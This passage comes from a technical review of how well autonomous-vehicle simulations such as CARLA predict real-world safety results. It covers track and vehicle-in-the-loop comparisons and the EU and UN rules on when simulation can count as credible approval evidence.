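The simulated and track verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs, the most possible for a simulator that gives one verdict per case. In case F1, the real car hit the dummy in one run and stayed 6.19 m away in another, so any single verdict for F1 would have been wrong half the time. The distances agreed less well than the verdicts. In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed farther from the pedestrian than the simulated car did.

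Simulation had flagged five of the six unsafe track runs, but the share of failures it missed depends strongly on which cases were chosen for the track. Cases that failed in simulation made up a third of the track runs but only 2% of the simulated cases. If the track rates applied to 1,000 randomly chosen cases, about 20 would be unsafe in simulation, and 12 or 13 of those would also be unsafe on the track. Of the 980 that were safe in simulation, one in 15, or about 65, would be unsafe on the track. Simulation would then have flagged only 16% of the unsafe track runs.

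That 16% is very uncertain, because the rate of one in 15 rests on a single run. The confidence interval for that rate alone would allow a share anywhere from 4% to 88%. The true share is probably higher than 16%, since two thirds of the safe runs came from cases close to unsafe ones, where the verdict is more likely to change.

### Why the GoMentum results differed

The researchers name four possible sources of disagreement: the starting conditions, the motion of the car or dummy, the sensor input, and timing differences between the computers that ran Apollo. The starting conditions were hard to control because the dummy's equipment could not start it automatically after a set delay, and a person had to start it by hand when a countdown ended. At 1 m/s, starting the dummy half a second late puts it 0.5 m behind its planned position, which is more than the 0.27 m by which F1 had failed in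 simulation.

Apollo's recorded data suggest a cause for each of the six unsafe track runs. In four, Apollo switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second while the car inched forward. None of these causes involves tyres or brakes. But in five of the six runs the simulated car had been unsafe too, so the causes explain the unsafe behaviour in those runs, not a difference between simulation and track. The researchers give no cause for the three safe runs of F1 and F2, so a difference in vehicle motion may have contributed to those results.

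The researchers also tried to remove the staging errors from the comparison. For four track runs, they entered the pedestrian's actual timing into the simulator and simulated each run five times. By a measure that allows for shifts in timing, the real and simulated paths still differed by an average of 0.9 to 1.4 m, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 m between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model uphill driving accurately. They conclude that their simulation was good enough to find useful track tests but could not support guarantees about the real car.

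### Replacing one part of the simulation at a time

When the results of a full simulation and a physical test disagree, engineers cannot tell from that comparison alone which part of the simulation caused the disagreement. They can narrow it down by replacing simulated parts with real ones.

| Arrangement | Car's motion | Sensor input |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated |
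| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added |
| Physical test | Real | Real |

Lambertenghi, Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used all four to test two driving systems with a small model car on indoor tracks. One system used a neural network trained on real recordings to steer directly from camera images. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor similar to a lidar and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

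| Scenario and system | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles, camera | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy obstacles, depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles, camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles, depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
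| Unfamiliar room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation matched the physical test only in the three rows where every run passed. With hard obstacles, it gave false alarms for the camera system and missed failures in the depth-sensor system. It also missed the camera system's failures in the unfamiliar room.

The camera system's false alarms persisted with the real car's motion but disappeared with real images, so the simulated images probably caused them. For the depth-sensor system, the researchers ran a more direct check by giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. All eight physical runs and all eight simulated runs then passed, which suggests that obstacle detection caused the physical failures. However, the number of runs was small. If both arrangements had the same failure rate, four failures in 16 runs would all occur in the same arrangement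 about 8% of the time.

Given the same commands, the simulated car turned left with a radius 45% smaller than the real car's, and its braking distance was 12% shorter. Yet when the planner had the true obstacle positions, the simulated and real paths differed by only 0.25 m. The system continually corrected its steering towards the planned path, which can compensate for a car that turns too sharply.

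Concluding that tyre and brake settings matter little in general would be risky, because the model car needed little grip. At its average speed of about 0.6 m/s, a turn with a radius of 1.1 m requires a lateral acceleration of only 0.3 m/s², whereas a full-size car swerving at 8 m/s² has little grip left for corrections.

### A real Toyota in a CARLA scene

*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (Beck, Huff and Chakraborty, 2024) provides more direct evidence about CARLA's vehicle physics. Beck and colleagues tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, with camera images from CARLA. In the software-in-the-loop runs, CARLA also calculated the car's motion. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, openpilot controlled a real Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. A bicycle model updated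 the car's position in CARLA from the RAV4's wheel speeds and steering angle.

In the main test, the car approached a stationary sedan or ambulance at a set speed of 48 km/h and had to stop behind it. The researchers ran this test 45 times in each arrangement, under different weather and lighting. They made another 24 runs in which the car followed a moving vehicle.

Many of the RAV4's stopping runs ended in a collision or near-collision, while the runs with CARLA's physics showed little sign of danger. CARLA supplied the images in both setups, so the difference most likely came from how the vehicle responded. The simulated car reacted more aggressively to openpilot's commands than the RAV4 did. Matějček had also found that CARLA's car responded to braking commands sooner than his Porsche did, although his control software may have caused part of the Porsche's delay.

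A slower response matters most when the driving software brakes late, and openpilot often overestimated the distance to the sedan. If openpilot starts braking at 48 km/h when the sedan is 25 m away, an extra 0.4 s of delay raises the required deceleration from 3.6 to 4.5 m/s².

The researchers gave the simulated car the RAV4's mass and steering ratio but kept the wheelbase of a Tesla Model Y, and they mostly used settings from an existing openpilot simulation tool. The comparison therefore does not show how a well-calibrated CARLA car would have performed. Their result shows that a simulation with an uncalibrated car can miss collisions, which is a strong reason to measure brake response before a test like this.

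A dynamometer also leaves out much of what happens on a road. The tyres grip rollers, braking does not shift the car's weight as it normally would, and the bicycle model assumes that the car moves as its wheels turn. The rollers must be as hard to slow down as the moving car would be, or the brakes will seem stronger or weaker than they are. Rain changed only the images, as is usual in CARLA. No track runs confirmed how often the RAV4 would have collided on a real road.

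AD-VILS, a vehicle-in-the-loop platform that Oh and colleagues described in 2024, also uses a full-size car. It combines the car's real actuators, positioning system and control computer with simulated traffic and sensor input. Lambertenghi and colleagues list speed, path, steering and yaw among the quantities compared in the AD-VILS evaluation, but no collisions or other safety outcomes. Such a comparison can show whether the platform reproduces a car's motion, but not how often a simulated safety result recurs on a physical car.

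### Disagreement between simulators

The same driving software can produce different test results in different simulators. Borg and colleagues (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two industry-grade simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite this work among studies that found discrepancies between simulators testing the same system, and between simulation and reality.

When two simulators disagree about the same scenario, at least one is wrong about the real car. Agreement proves less, because both may share an error, such as a missing brake delay. If each simulator misses 20% of real failures and their errors are independent, both would miss only 4% of failures, but with a shared error both could miss the same 20%.

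Biagiola and colleagues (2024) combined the predictions of different simulators and checked them against a digital twin of a small vehicle. Because the digital twin is also a simulation, a good match does not establish that the combined prediction would hold for the physical vehicle.

### Whether rankings and failure types recur

Some claims can be supported even if the simulated failure rate does not match the real one. To choose the safer of two driving programs, a team only needs the simulator to rank them correctly. The ranking may still be correct if the simulator makes every program look somewhat too safe.

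*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) offers some evidence that simulated safety results recur on physical vehicles. The study compared a 1:16-scale car with its digital twin on an 11 m track, at speeds of up to 5 km/h. Three neural networks had to keep the car in its lane while the researchers altered the camera images with effects such as blur or fog. DAVE-2 completed 38 of 95 laps without leaving the road in simulation and 29 on the physical track. Chauffeur completed 32 in simulation and 27 on the physical track, and Epoch completed 18 and 23.

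The three networks ranked in the same order in simulation and on the physical track, although only two laps separated first and second place on the physical track. Three networks would also rank in the same order by chance one time in six. When the alterations affected only brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the order changed. DAVE-2 completed seven of 15 laps in simulation and Chauffeur completed six, but each completed only one on the physical track. Epoch completed five in both and moved from last place to first.

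The study's results can also be used to compare how harmful the alterations were. The table shows how often the car left the track and could not recover, with results from the three networks combined.

| Alteration | Simulated laps | Physical laps |
|---|---|---|
| Weather effects | 83% | 82% |
| Noise | 65% | 68% |
| Blur | 48% | 76% |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 47% | 80% |
| Reduced resolution | 13% | 18% |

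Simulation correctly identified the most and least harmful alterations, but it greatly underestimated the harm from blur and lighting changes. It overestimated the harm from image changes designed to mislead the networks. With those changes, the cars failed 32 of 36 laps in simulation and 22 on the physical track. Chauffeur failed eight of 12 laps in simulation and none on the track.

Across all the ordinary alterations, 197 of 285 simulated laps failed, as did 206 of the 285 paired physical laps. The totals are similar, but different tests may have failed in each setting. With these totals, the simulated and physical verdicts could match in anywhere from 41% to 97% of the paired tests.

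Stocco and colleagues also trained separate copies of each network for the simulated and physical cars, using images from each car's own setting, so the two cars did not run quite the same software. Their study mainly concerns sensing, because they altered the images and kept the throttle constant. The physical car did steer less smoothly, which they attribute to noisier images, the car's actuators or delays between command and movement.

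The openpilot study contains stronger evidence that simulation can rank driving conditions. Beck and colleagues moved the virtual car along recorded paths and measured how far openpilot's vision system overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead. Across nine combinations of lighting, weather and target vehicle, larger average overestimates in simulation went with a shorter minimum time to collision for the RAV4, with a correlation of −0.90. For nine points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to −0.98.

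This method identified dangerous conditions without modelling the car's brakes because every test used the same RAV4, whose brakes affected all the conditions in much the same way. But the images came from CARLA in both cases, so the result does not show that the same conditions would be dangerous with a real camera.

In the small-car study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the ranking of two driving systems reversed between simulation and the physical track. With hard obstacles, the depth-sensor system looked perfect in simulation and the camera system looked useless. On the track, the camera system passed every run and the depth-sensor system failed half of them. The two systems depended on different sensors, and the simulator's errors worsened the camera system's results while improving the depth-sensor system's. Stocco's three networks all used the same camera, which may be why their overall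 ranking was more consistent between simulation and physical tests.

Brake strength can also reverse a ranking, as friction did in *DynLimit*. Suppose two controllers approach an obstacle at 50 km/h, and one starts to brake 30 m away while the other waits until 12 m. If the simulated car can brake at 10 m/s², both stop in time, and the controller that brakes later looks better because it loses less time. If the real car can brake at only 7 m/s², it needs 13.8 m to stop, so the controller that brakes later hits the obstacle. A ranking is therefore more trustworthy when the competing controllers use similar amounts of grip and braking.

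The type of failure can also recur, but in the small-car tests it did so only when the runs used real sensor data. In the mixed-reality runs with hard obstacles, the depth-sensor system had two collisions and two lane departures, the same as in the physical runs, and the collisions happened at the same place. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs it hit a different obstacle, so a team using those runs to decide what to fix could have focused on the wrong part of the track.

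### How much evidence exists

The table gives counts from the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues. The last two rows come from matching the survey's lists of studies with one another.

| Feature | Studies out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Tries to reduce the reality gap | 179 (76%) |
| Addresses perception, alone or with other aspects | 105 (45%) |
| Addresses actuation, alone or with other aspects | 40 (17%) |
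| Uses real actuation as the reference | 64 (27%) |
| Reports a measure of vehicle dynamics | 37 (16%) |
| Reports a measure of braking or deceleration | 4 (2%) |
| Reports a safety outcome, such as collisions | 34 (14%) |
| Uses a full-size vehicle | 76 (32%) |
| Uses a full-size vehicle and reports a safety outcome | 9 (4%) |
| Does both and compares simulation directly with reality | 6 (3%) |

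Perception receives much more attention than actuation. Some of the 17 studies that measured acceleration probably included braking, so the count of four braking studies may be too low. But only one study, by Reisgys and colleagues (2021), is listed under both braking and safety outcomes, so few researchers could have shown that an error in simulated braking changed a safety verdict. Only nine studies used at least three of the survey's four categories of measurement, and three used all four.

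The six studies in the last row include the GoMentum tests and more recent work, such as a development and validation platform that Arango and colleagues described in 2026. A study in that row may have compared something other than its safety outcome between simulation and the vehicle.

Other studies of full-size vehicles compare how the real and simulated vehicles move. Ganesan and colleagues (2025) ran the driving software Autoware in simulation and on a real electric vehicle. The survey lists speed, path error and steering among their measures, but no safety outcome. R-CARLA and the Munich race-car study also used the same software on real and simulated vehicles, and compared paths or lap times.

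These counts probably understate what companies have done, because the survey excludes industrial reports and other work without verifiable peer review. Companies that develop automated vehicles are well placed to produce paired results because they can replay their own road drives in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a collision-avoidance test method from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, as an example that links scenarios and pass criteria to a defined objective. A clear objective makes a test easier to judge, but outsiders also need the four counts of matching and conflicting verdicts. Academic studies are often hard to check too, since 80% of those surveyed released no code, data or other material.

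A useful paired test could be done with a few hundred track runs. If a team randomly chose 299 scenarios that the car had passed in simulation and ran them on a track without a failure, the formula that Akella and colleagues used would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the scenarios passed in simulation are unsafe on the real car. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up and another half a day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 299 runs would take 12 days.

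## What regulators and standards ask before accepting simulation as evidence

Manufacturers cannot test every scenario on a track, but regulators have little reason to trust a simulated pass rate on its own. Approval rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulation is credible, meaning that the model, its data, the people who use it and the tests used to check it are together good enough for one stated use. For example, a simulated car might be credible for straight stops from 30 to 60 km/h on dry asphalt but not for a swerve in the rain.

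A simulator that looks realistic may still respond poorly to driving commands. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, compared two driving simulators that generate video with a learned model instead of calculating physics. The simulator with the better-looking video followed driving commands less well. They argue that developers should declare the conditions in which a simulator is valid and reject its results outside those conditions.

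### The EU rules for fully automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route between hubs, or into a parking space. A national authority must approve the driving system of each vehicle type. The authority may consider simulations, track tests and road tests, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". It must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except any that do not apply to the conditions the vehicle is designed for.

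Several of these tests depend on tyres and brakes. In one, the vehicle follows another that brakes to a standstill at an average deceleration of at least 6 m/s². In another, a pedestrian dummy crosses at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), faster than the 1 m/s used in the CARLA pedestrian experiment and at GoMentum. Friction at the test site must match the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive. Testers may use any permitted load, and the manufacturer must document that the system works at every permitted load.

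A separate part of the regulation covers simulation, beginning with record-keeping. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation that produced data for approval, describe what changed between versions, and be able to trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it. It must also explain why it trusts the people who validate and use the simulation, and any outside product the simulation relies on, which would include CARLA if the manufacturer used it.

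The manufacturer must also document the measurements it used for validation, show that they cover the functions it wants to simulate, and describe how it calibrated the model. Noise, gaps and sensor errors in those measurements make the calibrated values less certain, and the manufacturer must account for that uncertainty later. If a model includes randomness, the manufacturer must report how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly.

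The manufacturer then describes the simulation's purpose, assumptions and limits, and justifies the difference it will tolerate between simulated and real results. The scrutiny a tool needs depends on how badly an error could hurt someone and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full credibility assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for those in between.

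Verification covers the code and the arithmetic. The manufacturer must look for input combinations that make the model unstable or unrealistic, and estimate numerical errors, such as those from long time steps. It must also run a sensitivity analysis and take extra care in calibrating the most influential values.

To validate a simulation, the manufacturer chooses which outputs to compare with physical measurements, such as speed over time, time to collision or the moment braking begins. It can validate separate models of the steering, brakes and powertrain, the whole vehicle in its surroundings, the sensors in their surroundings, or the complete system. The regulation requires one or more of these, so a manufacturer could in principle validate only the separate steering, brake and powertrain models.

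The measure used to compare a simulation with a real vehicle can hide errors. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Daza and colleagues ran the same planning and control software in CARLA and on a real road, then calculated how strongly the two sets of signals correlated, including steering angle, distance from the path and lateral acceleration. Correlation shows whether two signals rise and fall together, but it ignores a constant scale error. If a simulated car always braked exactly twice as hard as the real one, the correlation between their decelerations would be 1. An approval authority would also need to see the size of the errors.

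Finally, the manufacturer must work out how uncertainty in the inputs, the calibrated values and the model's structure affects the result, and add safety margins to match. It should separate natural variation from uncertainty that more measurements could reduce. To assess uncertainty in the model's structure, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches. For instance, an engineer could simulate the same swerve with a bicycle model and a four-wheel model.

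All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer maintains for as long as it uses the simulation. The authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests to check the complete simulation, but it may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the team's expertise with its own.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the part on simulation credibility unchanged. It adds technical requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers. Until now, the EU has admitted driverless vehicles through a scheme that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. Errors in simulated tyre grip matter least at the very low speeds used in parking, so simulating the first use to leave that scheme does not need a very accurate handling model.

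### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a global technical regulation, No. 26 according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). Countries that signed a 1998 agreement are expected to start bringing all or part of this regulation into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

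Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

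Both sets of rules build on what regulators call a multi-pillar method. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a regulation-tracking website, lists the pillars as virtual, track and real-world testing, an audited safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after sale. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The pillars compensate for one another's weaknesses. Simulation can cover thousands of variations, track tests can check a few of them with real tyres and brakes, and road driving can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate.

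According to UN News, virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A late amendment to the global regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 10 June, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limits. A toolchain is the set of programs that produce a simulated result, such as CARLA with a separate tyre model.

Assessors can also use simulation for their own confirmatory tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of an explanation the European Commission proposed in April 2026. These tests should stay within what the toolchain can handle. Simulation is reasonable for checking more combinations of speed and position, but rerunning a scenario with the manufacturer's own brake model would reproduce any error in that model, so an authority that doubts the braking performance needs a physical braking test.

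Interpretation of the UN rules is still developing. A guidance document was due before a working party in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), and workshops on applying the rules began on 15 October (GlobalAutoRegs). The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which covers cars that still need an attentive driver, also has an annex of credibility principles for virtual toolchains (EUR-Lex).

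The United States helped draft the global regulation. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether the draft was technically sound and compatible with US standards. The notice lists the manufacturer's testing system and environment among the draft's subjects but sets no accuracy requirement for simulations. A country that decides not to adopt the regulation must explain why in writing. UK approval law sets general conditions for virtual testing by manufacturers and test bodies, and *The Road Vehicles and Non-Road Mobile Machinery (Type-Approval)* (2022) replaced the accompanying flow chart.

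### Simulation in the approval of electronic stability control

Regulators already accept simulation in place of some physical handling tests. The main test in UN Regulation No. 140, which covers electronic stability control, is the sine-with-dwell manoeuvre at 80 km/h on a dry road. One second after the steering input ends, the car's yaw rate (how fast it is turning) must be no more than 35% of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%. With the larger steering inputs, a car of up to 3.5 tonnes must also have moved at least 1.83 m sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering began, so a manufacturer cannot pass by making the car barely respond.

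Once a vehicle has passed these tests physically, the manufacturer may use simulation to show that other versions of the same type comply. This saves a lot of track time, because one model may come with several engines, suspensions and wheel sizes. The simulation must represent the main influences on how the vehicle turns and leans, including the tyres, suspension, brakes and load. It must also include the stability control, either as software or by connecting the car's real control unit.

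The manufacturer validates the simulation by comparing it with physical runs of the same manoeuvre. The regulation requires "comparable" behaviour, judged by when and in what order the stability control intervenes, but does not specify a percentage error. The ISO handling standard for sine with dwell allows a more exact comparison. For each new version of the car, engineers change only the physical values that differ from those of the tested car.

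The simulation is therefore used only to predict whether a slightly different car would also pass a manoeuvre that a real car of the same type has passed. The steering input is fixed, the pass limits are numerical, and there is a physical test result for a similar car. A claim that driving software is safe in a city has none of these advantages. The software controls the steering and braking, other people react to it, and the dangerous case may be one that nobody has tested. The stability-control rule is good evidence that regulators will trust vehicle-dynamics simulation, but only when the simulated case differs slightly from one that has been physically measured.

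CARLA could not take even this small step until someone added stability control and gave its tyres realistic grip.

### Credible components and the whole simulation

A driving simulation combines models of brakes, tyres, sensors and traffic, sometimes from different suppliers. Barbedienne and colleagues argue that the combined simulation may not be credible even if every model in it is, because errors that are acceptable in each model can add up to an error that is too large.

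Suppose a car brakes from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, and a team accepts any simulated component whose error moves the stopping point by less than 1.5 m. The real brakes are 5% weaker than the simulated ones, which adds 0.7 m. The real delay is 0.1 s longer, which adds 1.4 m, and the real sensors detect the obstacle 1 m later. Each error is within the limit, but together they move the stopping point by 3.1 m. If the simulated car stopped 2.5 m short of the obstacle, the real car would hit it at about 10 km/h.

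Errors can also partly cancel each other, as they did in NHTSA's truck model, so replacing one component with a more accurate one can make the predicted stopping distance less accurate.

Testing the assembled simulation against a real vehicle would catch both problems, but Barbedienne and colleagues point out that the data are often unavailable. Early in development there is no vehicle to test, and carmakers and suppliers may be unable to share their measurements. They suggest asking how much each component's error affects the result the decision depends on, in the scenarios where the simulation will be used. Ordinary sensitivity analysis only partly answers this, because it varies a model's parameters but not its equations. For example, CARLA leaves out the drop in grip when a wheel locks, and varying its `tire_friction` setting cannot show how much that omission matters.

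NASA's standard 7009B sets requirements for modelling and simulation in any engineering field, covering traceable data, verification, validation, technical review and management. According to Barbedienne and colleagues, engineers have to review these requirements whenever they modify a model, so the standard best suits simulations where an error would be very serious. The standard is a useful checklist for a vehicle simulator but, like the EU rules, gives no systematic way to work out how errors pass from one component to another.

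Barbedienne and colleagues also object that credibility schemes rely mostly on what developers report about their own models. This objection fits research papers and many dealings between suppliers and carmakers, but it applies less to the EU regulation, which lets the authority run physical tests. The protection this gives depends on how often authorities use that power and whether they test the complete simulation or one component.

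### A CARLA paper against the EU requirements

These rules do not bind research papers, which seldom seek approval, but they are a practical way to see how far a paper's evidence is from what a regulator would accept. The table applies them first to a typical paper that uses CARLA's default physics, then to one that tunes the physics to match a safety argument.

| EU requirement | With default physics | What tuning changes |
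|---|---|---|
| Traceable versions and settings | Can meet it by publishing the code, CARLA version and vehicle values | Readers also need the tuned values |
| Competent team and trusted outside products | Can describe experience and checks on CARLA, but seldom has formal training records | Nothing |
| Documented data behind the model | Cannot meet it, because the generic values have no known measured source | Helps only if the assumed limits come from measurements |
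| Stated purpose, assumptions and limits | Can meet it | Makes the assumed limits explicit |
| Code checks and numerical error | Can meet it with shorter time steps and hand calculations | Nothing |
| Sensitivity analysis | Can meet it for values that a script can change | Nothing |
| Calibration to physical data | Cannot meet it | Nothing, if the target is an assumption |
| Validation against physical tests | Cannot meet it | Nothing |
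| Uncertainty carried into the result | Can vary friction and brakes, but needs measurements to justify the ranges | Nothing |
| Repeatable runs | Can meet it after checking for differences between runs | Nothing |

A careful team could meet about half of these requirements through desk work. The others require tests on a real car, which tuning the simulated one does not replace. To support a claim about straight-line braking, the team would need a modest set of measured stops. For a claim about emergency swerves, it would also need handling tests and probably a different vehicle model. Approval would still require physical tests of the complete driving system.

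### How accurate is accurate enough

None of these rules gives a number for how closely a simulated stop must match a real one. The EU regulation lets the manufacturer propose the measures and tolerances, and the authority decides whether the justification is good enough. Words such as "sufficient" and "proper" also leave the number of validation scenarios and the size of the safety margins to judgement. The UN rules leave similar room for judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a representative of Japan, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum that these rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

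This flexibility is reasonable because an error of half a metre could mean a damaged bumper in a car park but make no difference in a motorway stop with 20 m to spare. A single limit would be too loose for one use or needlessly strict for the other. But with flexible limits, two authorities could reach different decisions about the same simulator, and a manufacturer has an incentive to propose a tolerance that its model already meets.

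A team can limit this problem by deriving the tolerance from the safety margin before it sees the validation results. If every simulated car that passes stops at least 4 m from the obstacle, a 1 m error in stopping distance does not turn any pass into a failure. In the Audi's best geofence configuration, the median margin is 0.47 m, so the same error could turn more than half of the passes into failures.
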